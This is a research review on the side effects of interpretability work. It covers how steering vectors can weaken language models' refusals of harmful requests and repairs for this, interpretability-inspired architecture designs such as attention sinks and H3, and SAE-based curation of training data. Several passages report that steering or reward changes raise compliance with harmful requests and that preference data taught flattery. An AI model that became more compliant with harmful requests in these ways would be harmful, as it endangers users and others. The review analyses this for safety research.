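All these experiments score the model's own replies, but a company serving a model can also screen requests and replies with separate filters. Steering the model doesn't affect a filter that checks only the user's text. A filter on replies can catch harmful ones that the model should have refused to give. If it caught 95% of them, for example, Llama's rate of harmful replies would fall from 4.6% to about 0.2%. That assumes the filter works as well on steered replies as on others, which may be optimistic.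 Some steered replies in *The Rogue Scalpel* began with a disclaimer or presented the harmful content as fiction, and a filter might also be less reliable on JSON.

The team tested one public service, Goodfire's API for steering Llama. Steering with the "brand identity" feature at default settings produced harmful replies to several requests, though these were selected examples and can't be used to estimate a failure rate. If a service lets customers choose the steering vector, some customers will also look for damaging ones. The team deliberately built such vectors, which raised compliance with harmful requests about fourfold on average.

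Apart from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, this evidence comes from open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, some several years old. It is unclear how the best current models would behave. Greater size alone may not protect them, since attack success depended more steeply on the cosine in the larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

### Making steering safer

The most thoroughly tested repair comes from Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* They search for the direction whose removal from the steering vector best preserves the model's refusals of harmful requests, and ablate that direction instead of the known refusal direction. The steered behaviour has to stay close to the original, and the model shouldn't refuse more harmless requests than it did without steering. The table gives the average success rate of jailbreaks and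 plain harmful requests, with the worst case in brackets.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Ordinary steering | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

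The learned direction undid nearly all of the damage and left both Qwen models slightly or considerably safer than they were without steering. The tests included three kinds of attack that the search had not used. But the tests covered only three traits, which Li and Kasneci chose because models respond to them reliably. A developer also has to run a new search for every vector. The method would be worth trying on SAE features, where the known refusal direction is least informative.

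Xiong and colleagues tried the simpler change of adding harmful prompts to the data used to build the vector. In a preliminary study, this reduced the damage from compliance steering and kept its benefits.

Another approach is to steer only on some inputs. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng et al. (2026) train a method that barely changes the model's activations on harmless requests and pushes the model towards refusing harmful ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes related systems that use a probe or another internal signal to decide when to intervene. These systems aim to strengthen refusals, but a developer could instead use a probe to switch off a JSON vector whenever it detects a harmful request. This looks feasible as long as the probe reads the activations before the vector changes them, since Xiong and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate harmful from harmless requests with high accuracy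 before steering.

Even with these repairs, developers still need to test the steered model itself. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that compares steering methods on three models, found that side effects depend on the combination of method, model and type of safety, and that poor combinations can be severely unsafe. Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered version before release, and again whenever the developer changes the vector, layer or strength.

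## Interpretability findings in model architecture and inference

Several designs that made language models better or cheaper to run cite findings about models' internals, which makes them possible capability externalities of interpretability research. They don't all owe these findings the same debt. Some designers say that a finding gave them the idea. Others mention one only for comparison, or looked inside the model after the design already worked. (Developers can also use internal features to choose training data, which is a separate route to faster progress.)

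Most of these designs involve a transformer's attention layers. Each layer has many heads, which work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives each of them a score, s. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

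The head uses these weights to average the values, and outputs the result. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight.

### Induction heads and H3

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and, much later, "Ada" again. A head in an early layer adds a record of the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came just before it. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Ada" matches that record. The head then attends to "Lovelace" and copies it, making it a likely next word. The same steps work for an invented name because they don't depend on which words usually go together.

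Olsson's team argued that this ability accounts for most of in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the idea to investigate why state space models (SSMs) were worse at language than transformers. An SSM reads a text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, x, which it updates with each new input u to produce an output y:

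xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

A, B, C and D are learned matrices. The compute a state space model (SSM) needs grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, while the compute attention needs grows with the square of the length, because attention compares every pair of tokens. The drawback of an SSM is that its summary of the earlier text has to hold everything the model may need later.

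The team tested small two-layer models on two recall tasks. In the induction-head task, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the associative-recall task, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then saw "a" again and had to answer "2". The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two existing SSMs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), for the team's new H3 layer, and for attention.

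| Type of layer | Induction-head test | Associative-recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older SSMs couldn't reliably remember what came right after an event or compare tokens across a sequence. They designed H3 to do both. In its simplest form:

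output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are queries, keys and values, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. SSM_shift delays the keys by one token, so the layer has the key for "a" when it processes "2". The first multiplication lets the value "2" through to SSM_diag, which stores it. When "a" comes up again, the second multiplication releases the stored value. The layer thus carries out essentially the same two steps as an induction head, but without attention.

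The tests mattered for real language. On web text, models with about 125 million parameters reached a perplexity of 21.0 with H3, 20.6 with attention, 24.0 with GSS and 24.9 with S4D. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest reached 19.6, beating the transformer. However, H3's design gave an advantage of only 0.2 points over GSS once the model had some attention. A hybrid of attention and GSS reached 19.8, even though GSS alone had almost completely failed the induction-head test.

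A larger hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size. The speedup comes from the fixed-size summary of earlier text that state space models use, which they had before anyone described induction heads.

Fu and colleagues credit Olsson's work as the inspiration for their tests, but they also drew on other sources. Jimmy Ba and colleagues had used associative recall in 2016, and H3's multiplications come from linear attention, an earlier method for reducing the computation attention requires. Induction heads gave the team reason to think that success on such small puzzles would carry over to language.

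A forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, presents H3 as the first real case its author knew of in which interpretability led to a capability advance. Its author thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. The post also quotes the acknowledgements of Hyena, a 2023 successor to H3, which thank Olsson's team among others. *Zoology* (2023), on measuring and improving recall in efficient models, cites H3, Hyena and the work of Olsson's team.

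That forecast looks about half right. In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, Singh (2026) describes the current period as a hybrid era in which attention and SSMs are converging. The best-known later SSM is Mamba, by Albert Gu and H3's co-author Tri Dao. Singh finds only limited evidence that Mamba can retrieve exact details from a text, which would explain why designers keep some attention. But the attention–GSS hybrid predates H3, so the discovery of induction heads may have had little influence on today's hybrids. Olsson's finding has most clearly influenced how people judge architectures, as Singh's criteria for expressiveness include whether an architecture can implement induction heads.

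### Attention sinks and streaming

Softmax weights are always positive and add up to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant to it. Suppose a head gives three irrelevant tokens a score of 0 each. Since exp(0) = 1, each gets a weight of 1/3, and the head adds the full average of three useless values to the residual stream.

Adding a fourth token with a score of 3 raises the denominator to 23.1, since exp(3) is about 20.1. Each irrelevant token now gets 1/23.1, or about 0.043, of the attention. The three together get about 0.13, and the fourth token gets the other 0.87. If the fourth token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. If one of the three ordinary tokens then becomes relevant and its score rises to 6, it gets 95% of the attention and the fourth token gets only 5%. The fourth token is an attention sink, which absorbs attention when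 no other token is relevant to the head.

Transformers learn to use attention sinks without being designed to. The usual sink is the start of the text, since every later token can attend to it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of the heads of Llama and other widely used models.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named the phenomenon while trying to fix an engineering problem. A chatbot that runs all day has to store the keys and values of every earlier token in the KV cache, which keeps growing. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits its size, but models broke down as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. The example above shows why. Without the sink, the weight of each irrelevant token rises almost eightfold, from 0.043 to 0.333.

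With only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the position of these tokens mattered much more than their meaning.

Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens in the cache along with the recent ones. It needs no further training and stayed stable over texts of 4 million tokens. It was up to 22.2 times as fast as recomputing the recent window for every new token, the only other method that preserved quality. But the model still can't use anything that has left the cache. Xiao and colleagues report that NVIDIA, Intel and Hugging Face, among others, have built the method into their software for running models.

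This is the most direct path from finding to design of these cases. The team plotted where heads attended, tested an explanation by swapping tokens, and built the result into the method. This work fits the usual definition of interpretability research, although its purpose was more efficient inference rather than safety.

### Building a way out into the model

If models need somewhere to put spare attention, a designer can provide a place for it. Evan Miller proposed in 2023 to add 1 to the softmax denominator, so that the weights no longer have to add up to one. With three scores of 0, each token would get 1/4 and the three together 0.75. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a learned number, b, for each head instead:

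weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(b) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)]

With b = 3, the three tokens again get 0.043 each. The remaining 0.87 goes to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards it without scaling up the three tokens' shares.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the term in one sentence, which calls it "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", cites a source for each, and explains that it lets a head pay no attention to any token. The card doesn't say whether OpenAI got the idea from these findings, and its description of the architecture gives no measured gain from the term. Su and colleagues list modified softmax functions and learned attention biases among the main strategies for reducing sinks.

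In small experiments to test the benefit, Xiao and colleagues trained three models with 160 million parameters: an ordinary one, one with Miller's change, and one with a learned sink token at the start of every training text. The model with the sink token needed only that token and the recent ones to stream well, with a perplexity of 18.01. Miller's version still relied on other early tokens. The sink token didn't harm results on seven standard benchmarks or improve them much, so its main benefit was in streaming.

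It is also unclear how completely a term like b replaces the natural sink. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model with extra learned keys and values gave them most of its attention. The term in gpt-oss, however, has no value vector, so a head can't use it to add a constant to its output. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) hypothesizes that gpt-oss therefore still relies on unusually large activations at the first token to add this constant.

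Alibaba's Qwen team took a different approach. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's output, X is the current token's activations, W is a learned matrix, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 switches the head off for that token, so the head no longer needs an attention sink to keep its output small. Unlike OpenAI's b, the gate depends on the input.

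The team compared more than 30 variants. In the main comparison, they trained models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The best gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 58.8 to 60.8. Adding the same number of parameters as extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953 and did not improve the MMLU score. The gate added less than 2% to running time, and it let the team train smaller models at a learning rate that made an ungated model fail. It also reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

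The variants that Qiu and colleagues tested suggest that removing the attention sink did not cause the improvement. One gate that could never fall below one half left 45.1% of attention on the first token and still produced about half the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues say the gate helps because it makes the computation less linear and is close to zero for most inputs.

The absence of a sink may matter more for long texts. On a long-text benchmark, the gated and ordinary models, both trained on up to 32,000 tokens, scored almost the same at that length (79.8 and 79.5). After the team extended them to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at the new length and the ordinary one scored 31.7. The team thinks sinks adapt poorly to the extension method, but has no rigorous explanation.

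Qiu and colleagues wanted to know what gates contribute, a question raised by earlier gated architectures. They examined attention sinks after finding which gates worked. The interpretability work mainly served to explain the result, but it also gave the team a reason to try the long-text test, where the gain was largest.

### Retrieval heads and cache savings

StreamingLLM saves memory by discarding the middle of a text from every attention head's cache. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) shows that a small set of "retrieval heads" copies facts from distant parts of the text, and that compression methods such as StreamingLLM lose facts because they remove text these heads need. The paper recommends taking these heads into account when compressing the cache.

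Researchers find retrieval heads by hiding a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asking the model a question about that sentence. According to *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a head counts as retrieving a token when the model outputs that token while the head attends to it most. The head's score depends on how much of the hidden sentence it retrieves. The same heads remain retrieval heads after chat training or training on longer texts.

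Half a year after the discovery, *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) put the advice into practice. It combines two findings about attention by keeping the full cache for retrieval heads and only the sink tokens and recent tokens for every other head. The potential memory savings are large, since the cache for a million tokens takes at least 137 gigabytes in Llama-3-8B, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on a typical data-centre GPU.

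The team didn't use the existing score to identify the heads. They argue that it looks only at where a head attends and misses how much the output would change if the head lost access to distant text. So they measured that change with a gate α for each head:

output = α × (attention to everything) + (1 − α) × (attention to sink and recent tokens)

Each head's α started at 1, and the model's weights stayed fixed. Training pushed each α towards 0 unless this changed the model's internal state as the model recalled ten passkeys hidden in a long text. Heads whose α stayed high kept the full cache. The training took several hours on eight GPUs.

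The savings depend on the type of attention. In grouped-query attention, which newer models use, several heads share one set of keys and values, so the cache is already smaller.

| | Older multi-head attention | Grouped-query attention |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heads with a full cache | 25% | 50% |
| Reduction in memory | up to 2.55× | up to 1.67× |
| Speed-up in generating text | up to 2.18× | up to 1.50× |
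| Speed-up in reading the prompt | up to 1.73× | up to 1.63× |

The team reports minimal loss of accuracy. It also fitted 3.3 million tokens onto one GPU with Llama-3-8B, 6.4 times the normal capacity, but much of the increase came from storing the cache in 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

Xiao and colleagues explicitly credit the discovery of retrieval heads, and their design depends on the difference between the two types of head. But they may not have needed the discovery. The gates resemble an older technique for removing unnecessary filters from image-recognition networks, and the gates would have identified the important heads even if nobody had known what those heads did. Other teams were already profiling attention patterns to shrink the cache.

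### DeepSeek's Engram module

In January 2026, researchers from DeepSeek and Peking University introduced Engram, a memory module that gives a language model a large lookup table for short sequences of tokens. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026) motivates the module partly with earlier interpretability work. In one example that it reproduces, a model uses six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales", which it could have looked up. At the last word, the first two layers represent Wales as a country in the United Kingdom, the fourth represents a royal title, and only the sixth represents Diana herself.

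Engram takes the last two or three tokens, converts them into an address and fetches a stored vector, e, from the table. It computes a key k and a value v from e, and then compares the key with the current activations h:

α = σ(h·k / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors, and the formula leaves out a rescaling of h and k. The module adds roughly αv to the residual stream, so a stored meaning that doesn't fit the context has little effect.

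Engram outperformed a mixture-of-experts model, which has many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, on three tests. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used the same computation per token and were trained on the same data. Engram scored 60.4 on MMLU, compared with 57.4 for the mixture-of-experts model, and 55.9 compared with 50.9 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. On a test that required finding several facts in a long text, Engram's accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 84.2%.

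Before the team designed Engram, other researchers' published work on model internals had supplied an argument that early layers waste effort on fixed phrases. Afterwards, the team used two interpretability tools to explain Engram's gains. The logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token, showed that Engram models approached their final prediction in earlier layers. A comparison of representations found that layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the ordinary one. This fits the claim that Engram's lookup table leaves more layers free for reasoning.

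The decisions in between came from experiments. The team trained models with different splits between experts and memory, and giving memory 20–25% of the spare parameters worked best. They also tried the module at each of 12 layers in a smaller model. Layer 2 worked best, slightly better than layer 1, and the benefit shrank in deeper layers. Researchers could predict from the interpretability argument that early layers would work better than late ones, but not which layer would be best. Delays in fetching data from memory also influenced the final placement.

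Earlier models had already used tables for short token sequences, and their designers did not need the argument about wasted layers to build them. Interpretability therefore seems to have guided Engram's general direction and explained its success, while ordinary experiments determined most of the design.

### How much credit interpretability deserves

The grades below measure only how directly the designers credit a finding about models' internals, not how much the design improved.

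| Design | Credit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | Direct | The designers' analysis of sinks led to the rule of keeping the first four tokens |
| H3 | Direct | Induction heads inspired the tests that the layer had to pass |
| DuoAttention | Direct for the idea | The designers adopted the concept of retrieval heads but identified the heads in their own way |
| Engram | Partial | Earlier findings motivated the module, and experiments set its size and position |
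| Sink term in gpt-oss | Slight | The model card mentions sinks as something similar |
| Gated attention | Mostly afterwards | The designers compared gates first and analysed sinks later |

A sceptic could accept all of these grades and still argue that engineering produced most of the progress. Attention sinks are the best evidence for this view. Su and colleagues' review of more than 200 studies found that the early work from 2023 put sinks to practical use, research into their causes grew from 2024, and attempts to design them away followed in 2025. Several people were also converging on the idea at once. In 2023, Miller proposed the changed denominator, Bondarenko and colleagues tried gates as a way to make models easier to compress, and Han and colleagues proposed an attention pattern much like StreamingLLM's. If Xiao's team had never published, someone else would probably have found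 the same trick within months, so the paper's counterfactual impact on capabilities was small, even though the credit is direct.

So far, more detailed explanations of attention sinks haven't been more useful to designers. The observation that softmax weights must add up to one was enough for both OpenAI's sink term and Miller's proposal. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced GPT-2's sink to an interaction between three components. Replacing the first token's position signal with the second's reduced attention to the first position from 56% to 2%. But other architectures that lack at least one of these components also develop sinks, so a redesign based on GPT-2's circuit may not work elsewhere.

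The sceptical view fits H3 and DuoAttention less well. In both cases, one team published a finding and a different team later designed something around it. Training models to test an architectural idea is expensive, so a good hint about what to test is valuable even if researchers still need experiments to settle the details. With H3, the hint led to an SSM layer that closed most of the gap with attention. This contribution went beyond vocabulary, but the later hybrids suggest that its lasting effect was modest.

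According to one reply to the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, no capability advance credited to interpretability has contributed to a state-of-the-art model or lasted as models grew. That claim is now too strong if sink terms count, since OpenAI built one into a 117-billion-parameter model. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the term helped, or whether OpenAI added it because of research on sinks.

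Published credit is an imperfect measure of influence. Academics have reasons to cite generously, while companies often describe an architecture in a few sentences and leave out where the ideas came from. None of these six designs relied on sparse autoencoders or steering, the tools most closely associated with safety work. A leading company may have learned more from such tools about how to build its models, but it would have little commercial reason to publish that.

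## Choosing training data with a model's internal features

Sparse autoencoders have so far been more directly useful for choosing training data than for designing architectures. A developer who can see which features a problem or an answer activates can look for gaps, repetition and unwanted lessons in a dataset, and change the data before training. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for doing this, called SAERL, and tests whether it makes models more capable at mathematics.

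### How SAERL arranges a dataset

SAERL prepares data for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The team mostly used an algorithm called GRPO. The model attempts each problem eight times, a program checks the answers, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore try to pick problems of suitable difficulty, which they usually judge by success rates or difficulty labels. SAERL instead uses two descriptions of each problem, both based on the SAE features of small models.

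To build one description of a problem, SAERL uses an SAE for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to encode the problem and its worked solution, then records the average and maximum strength of selected features in each. This gives 960 numbers, and SAERL adds 26 simple statistics, such as length and the share of digits.

The other describes how training on the problem would change a model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters attempts the problem eight times. For every token it writes, SAERL computes the gradient γ, a vector that shows which change in the activations would most affect the training objective. SAERL then measures how far γ points along each direction d in the SAE's dictionary:

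change along a feature = γ·d

It averages the largest of these values over all tokens and attempts, and keeps their sizes for 256 features as a vector g.

SAERL uses g to drop redundant problems. It considers problems in order from the longest g, which is the strongest training signal, to the shortest. It drops a problem if the cosine between its g and that of any problem already kept is too high. Suppose there are only two features and the cosine limit is 0.9. Problem A has g = (8, 6), B has (4, 3) and C has (0, 4). SAERL keeps A because its g is the longest. It drops B because B points in the same direction as A, so their cosine is 1. It keeps C because the cosine of A and C is (8×0 + 6×4) / (10×4) = 0.6, which is below the limit.

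Problems that the small model always fails have a gradient of zero, but a better model may learn from them later, so SAERL adds them back. It doesn't add back problems that the small model always solves. In the main experiment, 44,510 of 103,022 problems (43%) remained.

SAERL then uses the activation descriptions to sort the remaining problems into ten clusters. A simple regression, fitted on 3,000 problems with difficulty labels, predicts how hard every other problem is. SAERL orders each cluster from easy to hard and alternates between clusters, so overall difficulty rises during training while the subject matter stays varied.

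The last step groups the problems into batches of 128, which the model trains on together. SAERL fills each batch from one cluster, then swaps eight of its problems with a batch of similar difficulty from another cluster. The team also tried swapping 0, 4, 16 or 32 problems, and eight worked best. In their explanation, each cluster engages one "functional region" of the model, so a batch from one cluster concentrates the update there, and the swap keeps other regions from being neglected.

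### What SAERL gained

The team trained two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. In the table, "steps" is the average number of training steps a method needed to match the lowest final score of any method on each benchmark.

| | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Steps, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B model | Steps, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on all the data | 49.5% | 537 | 60.0% | 313 |
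| Most accurate rival method | 50.6% | 463 | 61.4% | 250 |
| SAERL | 52.6% | 310 | 61.9% | 223 |

For the small model, the strongest alternative to SAERL orders problems by the dataset's own difficulty labels. For the larger model, it is GAINRL, which schedules problems using raw activations, without an SAE. SAERL outperforms GAINRL by only half a percentage point.

One of the six benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and the team counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right. SAERL's 7B model solved two more than the GRPO model, which accounts for 1.1 of its 1.9 points of average improvement. Without AIME, the improvement is about 0.9 points for the 7B model and 2.4 for the 1.5B model. The improvement is therefore fairly convincing for the smaller model but modest for the larger one.

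Either half of SAERL produces nearly all of the gain in accuracy on its own. On the 1.5B model, selecting problems without ordering them gave 52.4% accuracy, and ordering and batching the full dataset gave 52.5%. Combining the two mainly made training faster. Ordering alone gave 50.9%, hardly better than the 50.6% from ordinary difficulty labels.

For interpretability, the most important comparison is between SAE features and the raw activations they come from. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 50.8% when the team selected problems with raw gradients instead of the SAE, and from 52.5% to 50.3% when they built the curriculum from raw activations. The SAE therefore seems to help, but using one isn't enough by itself. *IRDS* (2026) also selects problems by their SAE features, favouring a set that covers many features, and it reached only 50.1% in the same experiment.

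SAERL's selection step took 32.6 GPU-hours, compared with 61.7 and 277.4 for two gradient-based alternatives. The 32.6 hours exclude the 468 GPU-hours spent training the two SAEs, but a developer can reuse SAEs across many projects or download ones that others have trained. The data arranged with small models also worked for the 7B model, so a developer needn't repeat the analysis on the model it wants to train.

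All of these results are for mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and for models far smaller than the leading ones. It is unclear whether the gain would hold for larger models or in subjects such as law, where it is harder to decide which answer deserves a reward.

### Development tools at Alibaba

Alibaba's Qwen team has tried a wider range of uses. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set of SAEs for seven Qwen models and six ways to use them in development.

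| Use | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering away from a fault or towards a style | Two worked examples | Removed stray Chinese from an English answer; changed modern Chinese prose to a classical style |
| Finding redundant benchmarks | Agreement with redundancy measured by running models, over 17 benchmarks | Rank correlation of about 0.85 |
| Detecting toxic text | F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, on English text | Above 0.90 |
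| Writing safety training data | Correct handling of harmful and harmless requests | 77.75%, against 72.00% with untargeted synthetic data |
| Reducing unwanted language switches | Share of answers with stray Chinese, 1.7B model | Fell from 0.81% to 0.22% |
| Reducing endless repetition | Share of answers that repeat endlessly, three models | Fell much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning |

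The benchmark test treats each active feature as a sign of a small skill. If a few questions activate most of the features that the whole benchmark does, the other questions probably add little. The method also compares benchmarks. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the features that the school-level GSM8K does, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. A developer who needs to rank many versions of a model could therefore drop GSM8K to save computation.

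For the safety data, the team looked for safety-related features that existing examples didn't activate. They had a language model write requests to match each feature's description, and kept only those that activated it. With 4,000 of these examples and 4,000 real ones, an 8B model came close to the safety score of 78.75% it reached with 120,000 real examples. But the score averages two kinds of error. Compared with untargeted synthetic data, the targeted data cut refusals of harmless requests from 36% to 20.5% but raised the success rate of harmful requests from 20% to 24%. The combined safety score improved because the model became more useful, even though it also became slightly less safe.

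To stop a model from slipping into the wrong language, Deng and colleagues added a penalty to ordinary training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ max(0, f − a)

Here f is the strength of a feature for the unwanted language, and a is the feature's average strength on text in the right language. The penalty applies only when f exceeds a. The penalty worked less well on an 8B model, where stray Chinese fell from 0.96% to 0.66% and benchmark scores rose or fell by up to about three points.

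Penalizing repetition features would also have discouraged useful repetition, such as copying out the options of a multiple-choice question, because the same features are active in both cases. The team instead steered one attempt in each group into endless repetition, so that it earned a poor reward and the model learned to avoid such repetition. These failures seldom occur in ordinary training. The effect on other abilities was mixed. A 30B model scored 82.4% on a multilingual mathematics test, compared with 77.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning, but its score for following instructions fell slightly.

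The team had first tried to steer the model towards good answers and reward those. This failed because steering couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning and made the text less natural. The team concluded that bad behaviour is easier to induce than correct behaviour, which fits the evidence that random steering vectors can weaken refusals. It also suggests that steering will help developers more by removing faults than by adding new abilities.

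### Inspecting preference data

After a model has learned to follow instructions, developers often train it on preference data, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one for the same prompt. The model learns to write more like the preferred answers, including in ways that nobody intended. If those answers happen to contain more bold text, the model will use more of it.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use SAE features to look for such lessons before training. The researchers, many of them from the interpretability company Goodfire, group features that tend to be active together into concepts, and group answer pairs that cover similar subjects. For each pair they compute u, which is positive when a concept's features appear more in the preferred answer and negative when they appear more in the rejected one. Then they calculate:

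lesson = average u inside the group − average u outside it

Suppose u for refusal averages −0.2 on dangerous requests and 0.1 elsewhere. Subtracting the second average from the first gives −0.3, a warning that the data will teach the model to refuse dangerous requests less often. The subtraction is necessary because preferred answers are often longer and activate more features of every kind.

The team applied this to Dolci, a widely used open dataset, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it to see whether the warnings were right. Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how strongly different concepts changed. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, partly because some of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test used prompts from Dolci and measured changes in SAE features, so it doesn't show that the method predicts behaviour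 equally well in other settings.

Dolci contained many pairs in which the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, and models trained on it refused fewer harmful requests. The same inspection also found tendencies to flatter users who had speculative ideas about physics and to invent links to support services. The tool therefore serves both quality and safety, since a developer looking for excess formatting may also discover that the data weakens refusals.

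Bhalla and colleagues tried four corrections. A developer can remove the data responsible, steer the model during training, or add a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model associates it with the prompt instead of learning it as a habit. The remaining option is to change the reward:

new reward = old reward − λs

where s measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept. For refusals, this worked most consistently across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It generally increased refusals of harmful requests without making the models refuse more harmless ones, and it kept much of the general ability that they gained from Dolci. Removing data can only prevent a lesson, whereas a large enough λ can teach the opposite one.

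A negative λ strengthens a concept instead. The team used this to make a model more playful, which somewhat reduced its general ability. Someone could also use a negative λ to reward compliance with harmful requests, and the inspection tool would help them find examples that teach it. But they would need to be able to train the model, and anyone who can do that already has easy ways to remove refusals. The tool probably helps careful developers more, since their problem is that they don't know what is in their data.

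The corrections were less precise than the inspection. Reducing one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually reduced others too. The team tried to prevent four narrow behaviours, including the flattery about physics, but only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount.

### Whether the features track reasoning

Research on supposed reasoning features gives some reason to doubt that SAE features reveal how a model thinks about a problem, as SAERL implies by calling its clusters "functional regions". Researchers typically find reasoning features by comparing a model's activations on worked reasoning with those on ordinary text and keeping the features that differ most. But worked reasoning contains many words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature could pass this test by responding to those words rather than to the reasoning.

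Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this by inserting a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into non-reasoning text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45–90% of the candidate features became more active. The team then examined 248 of the features that had not. For each one, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that it no longer did. None of the 248 therefore qualified as a reasoning feature. This standard is demanding, and many features for ordinary concepts might fail it too.

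One explanation is the sparsity loss used to train SAEs. Suppose a cue such as "wait" contributes 3 along one direction, while the reasoning itself contributes 0.3 along each of 100 other directions. Both parts have the same total length, since √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. If all the directions are at right angles to each other and the sparsity loss has weight λ = 1, it shrinks every feature strength by 0.5 and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue's feature keeps a strength of 2.5, while all 100 reasoning features are set to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for an idealised SAE. They don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features, none of which represents it alone.

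A smaller study, *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026), found a similar problem with the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Its SAE, trained on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions, had features that separated the two groups. But the high-reward solutions were much longer, and 99% of them had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier given only the length, the presence of a box and whether the reasoning section was finished had an AUROC of 0.70, and one that used ordinary word counts reached 0.75 on new examples. Much of the apparent difference in reasoning quality was a difference in whether the solution was complete. These are single runs and the 0.70 is quite uncertain, but any method that learns from rewarded answers could have the same problem.

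Individual features also depend on how much data the SAE was trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh and Mathai, 2026) compared SAEs for a small Gemma model with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of the features matched after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% matched after 50 million. Reconstruction often came close to the reference with much less data. An SAE can therefore describe activations well even if many of its features are not fixed parts of the model.

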